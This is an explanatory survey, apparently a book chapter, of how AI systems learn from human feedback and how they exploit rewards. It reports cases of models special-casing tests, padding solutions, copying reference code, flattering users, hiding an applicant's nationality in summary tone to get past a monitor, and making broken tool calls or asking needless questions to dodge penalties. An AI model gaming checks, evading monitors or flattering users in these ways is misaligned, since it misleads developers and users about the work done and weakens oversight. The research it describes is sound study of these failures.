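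Suppose the delivery robot is one step from the door. Its trainer gives 10 points for delivering the parcel, 1 point for any other step towards the door, and only −0.2 for a step away, because she doesn't like to be harsh. Stepping back and forth then earns 0.8 points per round trip. Whether this beats delivering the parcel depends on the robot's *discount factor* γ (gamma). A reward t steps in the future counts for γ^t of its full value, so stepping back and forth forever is worth (γ − 0.2) ÷ (1 − γ²).

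| Discount factor | Deliver now | Step back and forth forever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 0.99 | 10 | 39.7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.7 |
| 0 | 10 | −0.2 |

The robot delivers the parcel only if γ is below about 0.96. When γ is 1, the loop yields more total reward than delivery, however large the reward for delivery is.

Knox and Stone tested this with a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Using models of how 19 people rewarded the car, they trained new learners on the predicted rewards. With γ = 1, all 19 learners ended up with the worst possible result, using all 400 steps without reaching the goal. With γ = 0.99, 18 did. The learners often drove well at first and got worse with more training. All 19 also collected more predicted reward at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, even though they did worse at the task.

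The 19 people had trained a learner that maximized only immediate reward, and they might have rewarded one that also counted future reward differently. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which people trained learners with various discount factors from the start. They conclude from both experiments that a learner should discount future human reward heavily in tasks that end at a goal.

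Treating praise as advantage also removes the loop. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step and, because it is still clumsy, typically needs three more steps to reach the door from one position and six from the position behind it. A step forward between them has an advantage of 6 − 3 − 1 = 2, and a step back has an advantage of 3 − 6 − 1 = −4. The round trip adds up to −2, the points lost on two steps, so the robot could never gain from the loop if the trainer gave true advantages. Real trainers praise too much for this to hold, but COACH, which treats feedback as advantage, doesn't add up feedback over future steps, so even a generous trainer's feedback leads the robot to the door.

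Knox and Stone point out a drawback of these remedies: a learner with γ = 0 can learn which actions the trainer likes, but not what those actions are for. If someone blocks the usual corridor, a robot that has learned the goal can plan another route, while one that has learned only which steps earned praise may be stuck. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) kept more of this foresight by making the task continuous, so that reaching the goal no longer cut off the learner's future rewards. People could then successfully train far-sighted learners, but problems returned when the learner mostly updated its estimates for situations close to its current one.

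### Padding, shrinking and skipping steps

Language models that act over many steps can also collect reward for individual steps instead of finishing the task. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent that received extra reward for good steps, such as inspecting the footage. Late in training, it kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a result, so its step reward rose while its outcome reward fell. Fading out the step reward between updates 20 and 30 fixed this. The agent then averaged 0.568 on three types of task, compared with 0.559 for training on outcomes alone, so the step reward added little to the final score.

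In maths, the way models exploit step scores depends on how those scores enter the reward. Two experiments, *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) and *Stop Summation*, tried four rules between them:

| Rule | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| Reward the share of steps judged correct | Split easy work into many steps |
| Divide each step's mark by the number of steps | Put the whole solution into one step |
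| Add up the step scores | Write down thoughts without solving the problem |
| Use only the worst step's score | Reply "Thank you" or nothing at all |

Rahman and colleagues tested the first two rules. In the first, a reward model judged every step and then the whole solution, and the reward was

0.4 × (share of steps judged correct) + 0.6 × (1 if the reward model accepts the solution, otherwise 0)

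Suppose a ten-step solution contains one mistake and the reward model rejects the solution. The reward is then 0.4 times the share of sound steps, or 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the learner splits the nine sound steps into 38, the reward rises to 0.39 with the mistake still there. During training, the number of steps rose along with the reward. The learner solved one problem in 19 steps early on and in 39 steps later, with the same answer. The longer solution opened with "First, we need to understand the problem and the notation used."

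The main remedy was to have the reward model check every step but to base the reward only on its final verdict. This required strict format rules. Without them, the model being trained learned to add an easy, unrelated problem to the end of its solution, and its accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero. In one case it gave a wrong answer to a question about a walk, then multiplied a small matrix, and received full marks.

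With the format rules, the model got 41.1% of competition problems right, compared with 38% for a model trained with an answer key. Rahman and colleagues also tried withholding credit from wrong steps in successful solutions, and blame from correct steps in failed ones. This raised the score to 44.0%, but the model padded its solutions unless they also penalized extra steps.

The reward model in *Stop Summation* gave higher scores to introductory thoughts than to attempts at a solution. When the researchers added up these scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. Using only the worst step's score removed the incentive to pad replies with introductory thoughts, and training went well until about update 270. But an empty reply contains no bad step, so the policy eventually learned not to attempt the problem. Adding answer checks on a tenth of the problems prevented this and raised average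 accuracy on five tests from 49.3% to 53.3%. Training with only answer checks, on all the problems, gave 48.3%.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns of a failure that is harder to notice than padding, in which a reward model favours steps that look plausible and the policy learns to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

### Passing the test without doing the task

Outcome scores can fail in a similar way, because a test checks only part of what a developer wants. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) altered the tests in coding benchmarks to contradict the written task and told models to follow the written task, so a model could pass only by cheating. For example, the task might be to write a function that recognises prime numbers, while the test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. A model can pass by adding a special case for 7.

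GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 on 48%. Other language models used as monitors detected 86–89% of the cheating on the simpler benchmark but only 42–65% on the more complex one.

*Every Model Cheats* (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges. Without any instruction against cheating, 37.1% of the passes involved it, and 21 of the 22 models cheated. A strict instruction, a few sentences long, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, and the models solved at least as many challenges honestly. So the instruction conveyed some of the intent that the pass mark left out, but not all of it, since eight models still had passes that involved cheating, and the cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the systems that ran the test.

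Both studies tested finished models, so they can't show that training on outcome scores caused the cheating. *Kevin* (2025) describes cheating that appeared during such training. The model had to write its own code for graphics chips, but a small early version often copied the reference code it was supposed to replace.

In this experiment, the weaker learner cheated more. If a model can't do the task honestly, only its cheating attempts earn a reward. Scoring each attempt relative to its group strengthens the incentive to cheat. If one of eight attempts passes by cheating and the rest fail, that attempt gets a credit of about +2.65, whereas four honest passes out of eight would get +1 each. The researchers switched to a stronger model, which had more honest successes to learn from. It still sometimes rewrote only the simple operations and left the important ones untouched, so they gave zero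 to any answer that relied on the standard library's versions.

### Too much optimisation against comparisons

When a reward model is trained on comparisons, the learner can exploit the model's mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this develops, using a "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The researchers trained other reward models, called *proxies*, on the gold model's judgments and optimised policies against the proxies. They could then check whether the policies' scores from the gold model also improved.

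The gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed the formula

gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

where d measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting policy (it is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence). The constants α and β depend on the reward model. If α = 1 and β = 0.4, the score peaks at about 1.8 when d is 4.5. It returns to zero when d is about 12.2, and beyond that the policy is worse than it was before training. A developer who sees only the proxy's score can't tell when the policy has passed the peak.

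More capable learners weren't more prone to this. Larger policies gained less from the training, but their gold scores peaked at about the same distance from the starting policy, with about the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The effect depended on how far training had moved the policy. Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point didn't measurably improve the gold score it reached at a given distance.

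Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, and found that the same formula fitted how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers. Policies exploit length, among other features, but correcting for it didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse.

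More comparisons should make a reward model harder to exploit, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments varied the number of comparisons without finding a law for its effect. Developers therefore have no established formula for how much a given set of comparisons can improve a policy.

### MONA

Some reward hacks take several steps, each of which looks acceptable by itself. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trained a language model to write ten tests for a programming problem and then code that passed them. A second model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they were thorough. For a sorting problem, the model learned to write the same test ten times, using an already sorted list. Its code then returned the list unchanged and passed every test.

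In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing the tests also reinforces the earlier decision to write easy ones. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) cuts this link. At each step, the learner maximizes only

reward for this step + the trainer's approval of where the step seems to lead

Later rewards don't count towards an action's value, as with a discount factor of zero. The learner can still act with foresight, but that foresight comes from the trainer, who approves actions based on what she predicts they will lead to, not on what actually happens afterwards. The learner gains nothing from writing easy tests unless the trainer approves of it.

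Farquhar and colleagues also tried this on loan decisions. They generated applications with an income, expenses and a nationality. The "right" decision matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time, but all the applicants to accept were Welsh and all those to reject were English. A language model handled each application in two steps:

1. It summarised the application, and a monitor penalized any mention of nationality.
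2. It accepted or rejected the applicant after reading only its own summary. It received +1 for the "right" decision and −1 for the wrong one.

A model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored well above that, while the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. The model had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances neutrally, but when the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it wrote that her low disposable income "needs careful consideration". Its score fell sharply when the researchers swapped nationalities in this way but kept the original answers.

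With MONA, the model received the same rewards, but the reward for the decision didn't affect how it learned to write summaries. It scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference.

The monitor contributed little. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still hid the nationality. They think the model already tended not to mention it. The experiment shows the benefit of cutting the link between steps, but not that the trainer's approval taught the model much.

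The source of the approval does matter. In another version, the researchers had a frozen model read each summary and make the decision, then used the result as the summary's approval. The hidden signals came back, because a summary that hinted at nationality led to better results. Many automatic step labels for maths have the same weakness, since they also depend on how attempts turn out.

Models trained with MONA earn less of the reward that ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes. In the loan task, the lost reward came only from discrimination that the researchers didn't want. In the programming task, the MONA model passed fewer of its own tests but did better on a separate set of thorough ones. In other tasks, the lower reward could mean the model does the intended job less well. Farquhar and colleagues tested a small grid world where a robot could block a camera to get rewarded twice.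 When the approval was noisy, the robot had to look several steps ahead to do the job reliably, but looking too far ahead led it to block the camera.

MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes a single step, such as code that simply lists the answers the tests expect, or flattery that a rater likes. (A case of flattery in ChatGPT comes later.)

### Is it safer to judge the process?

The safety argument for judging the process is that a trainer who scores only outcomes rewards any method that produces a good one, including harmful methods she didn't anticipate or can't recognise. If she judges the steps instead, she can limit rewards to methods she understands and endorses.

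Farquhar and colleagues accept this only in part. If the learner also gets credit for the outcome, step scores reward a process that looks good and gets results, which can include a hidden trick, as it did with the loan model. They compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves behind the bacteria that resist it. On this view, the trainer has to judge the steps and also keep later outcomes from influencing them.

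The main objection, as with chip design, is that the trainer may reject good methods she doesn't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. A trainer approving moves one at a time would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues agree that finding such a move with MONA would be "difficult, if not impossible".

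The objection is strongest where the outcome score is reliable. In Go, the goal is to win, so a strange move that wins must be a good one. But if a strange way of choosing loan applicants scores well, the trainer can't tell from the score whether it is a discovery or a hack. Her choice then depends on whether she would lose more by missing a brilliant method or by rewarding a harmful one.

The trainer can reduce the loss by approving steps less strictly. The safest rule is to approve a step only if she could finish the task from there herself, but that limits the learner to plans she could carry out. She could instead approve any step that she can see is useful, since judging a plan is usually easier than making one. She could also ask a research team or set up a prediction market, although traders might approve a summary because they noticed the hidden nationality and expected the summary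 to score well.

Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the trainer can judge accurately, as long as the learner can't do unacceptable harm within it. For a very capable learner, the steps may be small, so the trainer has more of them to judge.

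## Observations from deployed systems

Companies that run chatbots, coding assistants and robots collect feedback from people doing real work, in much larger amounts than laboratory experiments can. Their documents describe which kinds of feedback they chose and what happened next, though the companies decide which results to publish. It is seldom clear which kind of feedback produced an improvement, because a company usually changes several things between versions.

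### Chat assistants

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, helped make comparisons the usual feedback for chat assistants. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the model first imitated answers that people had written. Raters then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. OpenAI used rankings because they produce comparisons faster. A rater who ranks nine answers supplies 36 pairwise comparisons after reading nine texts, rather than reading two texts for each comparison. The 36 comparisons carry at most 18.5 bits of information, because many follow from the others.

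OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training a model on a mixture of feedback. The model first imitates ideal responses from people or existing models, then learns from several reward signals. In choosing these signals, OpenAI considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, its written description of how its models should behave. The post doesn't give the weight of each signal. DeepSeek also trained R1 on a mixture, using answer checks for maths and comparisons for helpfulness, after rejecting rewards for individual reasoning steps.

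### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's main models at the time, and began to withdraw the update three days after the rollout finished. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks that users give ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

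This could happen as follows. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings average 0.3 for the honest answer and 0.8 for the flattering one. If user ratings make up 30% of the reward, the honest answer scores higher, 0.79 to 0.66. If they make up half of it, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65, even though the primary signal still rates the honest answer 0.4 points above it.

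OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings probably contributed, but OpenAI's account doesn't show how much.

OpenAI's tests before the release missed the sycophancy for different reasons. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the update. But OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it during the test too, so the test could not be an independent check.

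Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results look good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records what a user thinks of an answer on reading it. She may think differently a month later, after acting on bad advice, much as a learner who does well in practice may do badly on a retention test. OpenAI had already discouraged sycophancy in its Model Spec, but the combined reward failed to convey this part of its intent to the model.

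### Coding assistants that learn from their users

Cursor is a code editor with a model called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer can accept a suggestion with the Tab key or reject it. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on which suggestions programmers accept or reject.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

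0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion, among other things. In 2022, GitHub's Copilot used an older approach, which left the model unchanged and used a second program to hide suggestions that scored too low.

Cursor's training method needs feedback on the current version of the model, since feedback on an older version is about suggestions that the new one might not make. The company takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected fewer, so the model seems to have learned mainly when not to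 make a suggestion.

A programmer may accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later, so acceptance is only a rough sign of what she wants. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new Copilot model had a 12% higher acceptance rate and produced 20% more characters that programmers accepted and kept. For a related model that suggests edits, GitHub found that imitation could teach what makes a good edit but couldn't explicitly teach what makes a bad one, so it added reinforcement learning with an automatic grader.

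Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, an agent that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that each cycle turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, and that Cursor can release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The model also responded 10.3% faster, which may have pleased users regardless of the quality of its code.

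Composer found ways to exploit the reward:

- **Broken tool calls.** Composer uses tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally threw away examples in which it called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task, because it then escaped the penalty. Cursor now counts these calls as failures.
- **Unnecessary questions.** Composer learned to ask for clarification instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Its rate of editing would have collapsed if Cursor hadn't noticed and changed the reward.

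In both cases, Composer could avoid a bad score by doing something that wasn't scored. Tab can also avoid a bad score by showing nothing, which earns 0, but Cursor wanted Tab to use that option. Whether doing nothing is restraint or evasion depends on the task, so a developer who sets the reward for it has to decide which one to encourage.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed with real users, because they are trying to get work done and notice when the model fails. That is plausible for broken tool calls, but the argument holds only if users dislike the hack, and many people who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o liked it.

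### Hints at a single mistake

One of Composer's attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a reward for the whole attempt says very little about any one decision. For a later version, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes an additional kind of feedback, aimed at particular mistakes:

1. Composer tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message and carries on with the task.
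2. Cursor goes back to that point in the record and inserts a short hint, such as a list of the available tools.
3. The same model, now with the hint in front of it, gives the wrong tool a lower probability and a suitable one a higher probability.
4. Training moves the model *without* the hint towards those probabilities, for that turn only.

Cursor's method is on-policy distillation, but the teacher is the learner itself, given a hint. The hint can convey something no model has learned yet, such as a preferred coding style, as long as the model understands the hint well enough to act on it. The method also avoids one of DeepSeek's difficulties with step rewards, since Cursor has to judge only the turns it wants to change. The whole attempt still receives its usual reward.

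Cursor used hints for behaviour ranging from coding style to the way Composer communicates, but it gives no figures for their separate effect. It also trained Composer on 25 times as many artificial tasks as it used for the previous version. In one type of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program and Composer has to rebuild it, with the program's own tests as a pass/fail mark. Composer sometimes recovered the deleted material instead. Once it worked out the format of a leftover cache file and read a deleted function's signature from it. Another time it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. Cursor discovered these tricks by having AI agents monitor the training, not from the test results.

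### What a user's edit means

When someone rewrites an AI's draft, her edit can be read in several ways. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compare three:

- **As a correction.** The edited text is what the model should have written, so the model learns to imitate it.
- **As a preference.** The edited text is better than the draft, but not necessarily ideal.
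- **As a cost.** The more the user had to change, the worse the draft was.

The best way to interpret edits depends on how thorough they are. Suppose a user likes emails to be brief, formal and structured, but fixes only the greeting of a draft because she is in a hurry. A model that imitates her edited email learns to write long, unstructured emails with a formal greeting, while one that treats the edit as a preference correctly learns only that the new greeting was an improvement.

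Misra and colleagues define γ as the smallest chance, for any draft, that an edit produces the ideal response. Under their assumptions, an edit shrinks the gap between the model's responses and the ideal ones to at most (1 − γ) of its former size. If γ is 0.3, up to 70% of the gap can remain. A model that only imitates edits can't close the remaining gap by training on more edits of the same kind. Learning from preferences doesn't have this limit, but it requires drafts varied enough to show which changes matter.

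The size of an edit can also be a misleading measure of its importance. Changing "Tuesday" to "Thursday" alters only one word, but it may matter more than rewriting a paragraph. And size alone doesn't show what the user changed.

The researchers tested the first two readings with a language model in the role of the user. It had hidden preferences that depended on the kind of text. A "thorough" user edited for all of them and a "partial" user for only some. After training, a thorough user edited 200 new responses from each model. The figures show how much she had to change, relative to the length of the response, so lower is better:

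| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Corrections | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferences | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, corrections lost most of their benefit for summaries when the edits were partial. Preferences did better than corrections in both tasks with partial edits. But with thorough edits, training on preferences produced worse summaries than no training. Some of the models trained on preferences also repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers had to trim their output.

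Using both readings together worked far better than preferences alone for summaries but no better for emails. The last row comes from a program that tried the three trained models and increasingly used whichever one's drafts needed the least editing. It never had the lowest cost, but it was never more than about 0.16 behind the best. Misra and colleagues analysed the cost reading only in theory, although this program uses the cost to choose between models. The simulated users had fixed preferences and never abandoned a draft to start again, so the experiment needs repeating with people.

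### A robot that learns from demonstrations, takeovers and success labels

The robotics company Physical Intelligence combined three kinds of feedback in a method called Recap. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) compares it to learning from a teacher who first shows how to do something, then corrects the pupil's mistakes, and finally lets her practise. A two-armed robot learned to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe how each signal enters training:

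| Signal | What a person does | What the robot's model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Performs the task by remote control | Her actions, all marked "positive" |
| Success label | Judges a finished attempt | The robot's own actions, which a second model marks "positive" or "negative" |
| Takeover | Takes control when the robot makes a mistake | Her actions, all marked "positive" |

The second model handles credit assignment by learning from the success labels to predict how many more steps the robot will need. If it predicts 100 steps, and then predicts 40 more after the robot has taken 50, the robot has saved 10 steps, so its actions have an advantage of +10. If the second prediction is 90 instead, the advantage is −40. When the robot picks up part of the espresso machine at a bad angle, the predicted number of steps should rise at once, even if the robot doesn't fail until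 it tries to insert the part.

The robot's model trains on both good and bad actions, with each action's mark as part of the input. During deployment, the model always receives the mark "positive", so it produces the kind of action that had that mark in training. The company can therefore use failed attempts without teaching the robot to repeat them.

Adding the robot's own experience and takeovers to demonstrations of the task more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and varied laundry. Failures fell by about half. Several smaller tests give some idea of what each signal contributed.

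When the robot folded T-shirts and shorts, success labels without any takeovers raised its output by 50% over two rounds of 300 attempts. In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar centred and facing up, from a starting position that often led it to fail. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. Nobody had taken over to show it what to do with the collar, so the success labels alone conveyed the stricter standard.

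In each round of box assembly, the robot made 600 attempts without help and 360 with human takeovers. Output fell after the first round and doubled in the second. Amin and colleagues didn't repeat this without takeovers, so the result can't show what the takeovers added. In a later version of the paper, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the unaided attempts instead, using T-shirts and shorts. A robot trained only on demonstrations and takeovers did worse than one also trained on its own unaided attempts.

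The researchers see takeovers as a way to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself. They point out that a takeover interrupts the task, that even experts correct inconsistently, and that corrections do little to improve details such as speed. Marking every takeover "positive" assumes that the person acted well, but in the laboratory study of takeovers described earlier, human actions were often no better than the robot's. The company tested each robot in the setting where it had collected the data, so the results are little evidence of whether the robot would do what its trainers want somewhere else.

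### Later robot models

Physical Intelligence has since changed both the unit and the content of its feedback. In *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), a small network practises only the hardest stage of a task, such as inserting a network cable, and adjusts the main model's movements. Operators can take over when the robot gets stuck. Judging one stage rather than a whole long task makes credit assignment easier, and the cable task needed only 15 minutes of robot data, spread over two hours. Half of the final attempts were faster than every human demonstration in the data.

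*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) makes feedback part of the robot's instructions. Each training attempt comes with its speed and a quality score from 1 to 5, and people mark the segments that contain mistakes. The robot learns what fast, slow, careful and clumsy attempts look like, so a user can ask for a fast, high-quality one without mistakes. People can also use words to coach the robot through an unfamiliar task, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The company then trains a model on records of that coaching, so that the model can give the robot the same kind of step-by-step instructions by itself.

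Outside companies now adapt these models to their own robots. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a common routine in which they collect demonstrations, train the model, and test the robot. They then use the robot's failures mainly to decide what to demonstrate next. One laundry business that works with Physical Intelligence also tracks how often its remote staff have to step in.

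### How builders divide the work

The companies use different technology, but they give similar jobs to similar kinds of feedback:

| Job | Chat assistants | Coding assistants | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish the basic behaviour | Ideal responses | Examples of good edits | Demonstrations |
| Improve on it | Rankings, thumbs and other reward signals | Acceptance, lasting edits and tests | Success labels and time taken |
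| Fix particular mistakes | Not described | Hints at single turns | Takeovers |
| Check a new version | A/B tests, automated evaluations and expert testers | A/B tests and automated evaluations | Success rate and successes per hour |

Builders start with examples because scores and comparisons are of little use until the learner sometimes does well. Feedback on the learner's own attempts then lets it do better than the examples, as with the robot that inserted cables faster than its operators. When builders give feedback on individual actions, they mostly reserve it for mistakes they have noticed, which takes much less work than judging every step.

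The A/B tests also use comparisons, in this case between whole policies. An A/B test covers far more situations than a rater could, but it records only what users notice and respond to during the test.

Adding a feedback channel doesn't always help. OpenAI's thumbs signal was informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it may have helped weaken a signal that OpenAI needed more. These companies mostly discovered the problems they describe through information outside the reward, such as expert testers' unease, a falling rate of edits, or agents' reviews of Composer's work.
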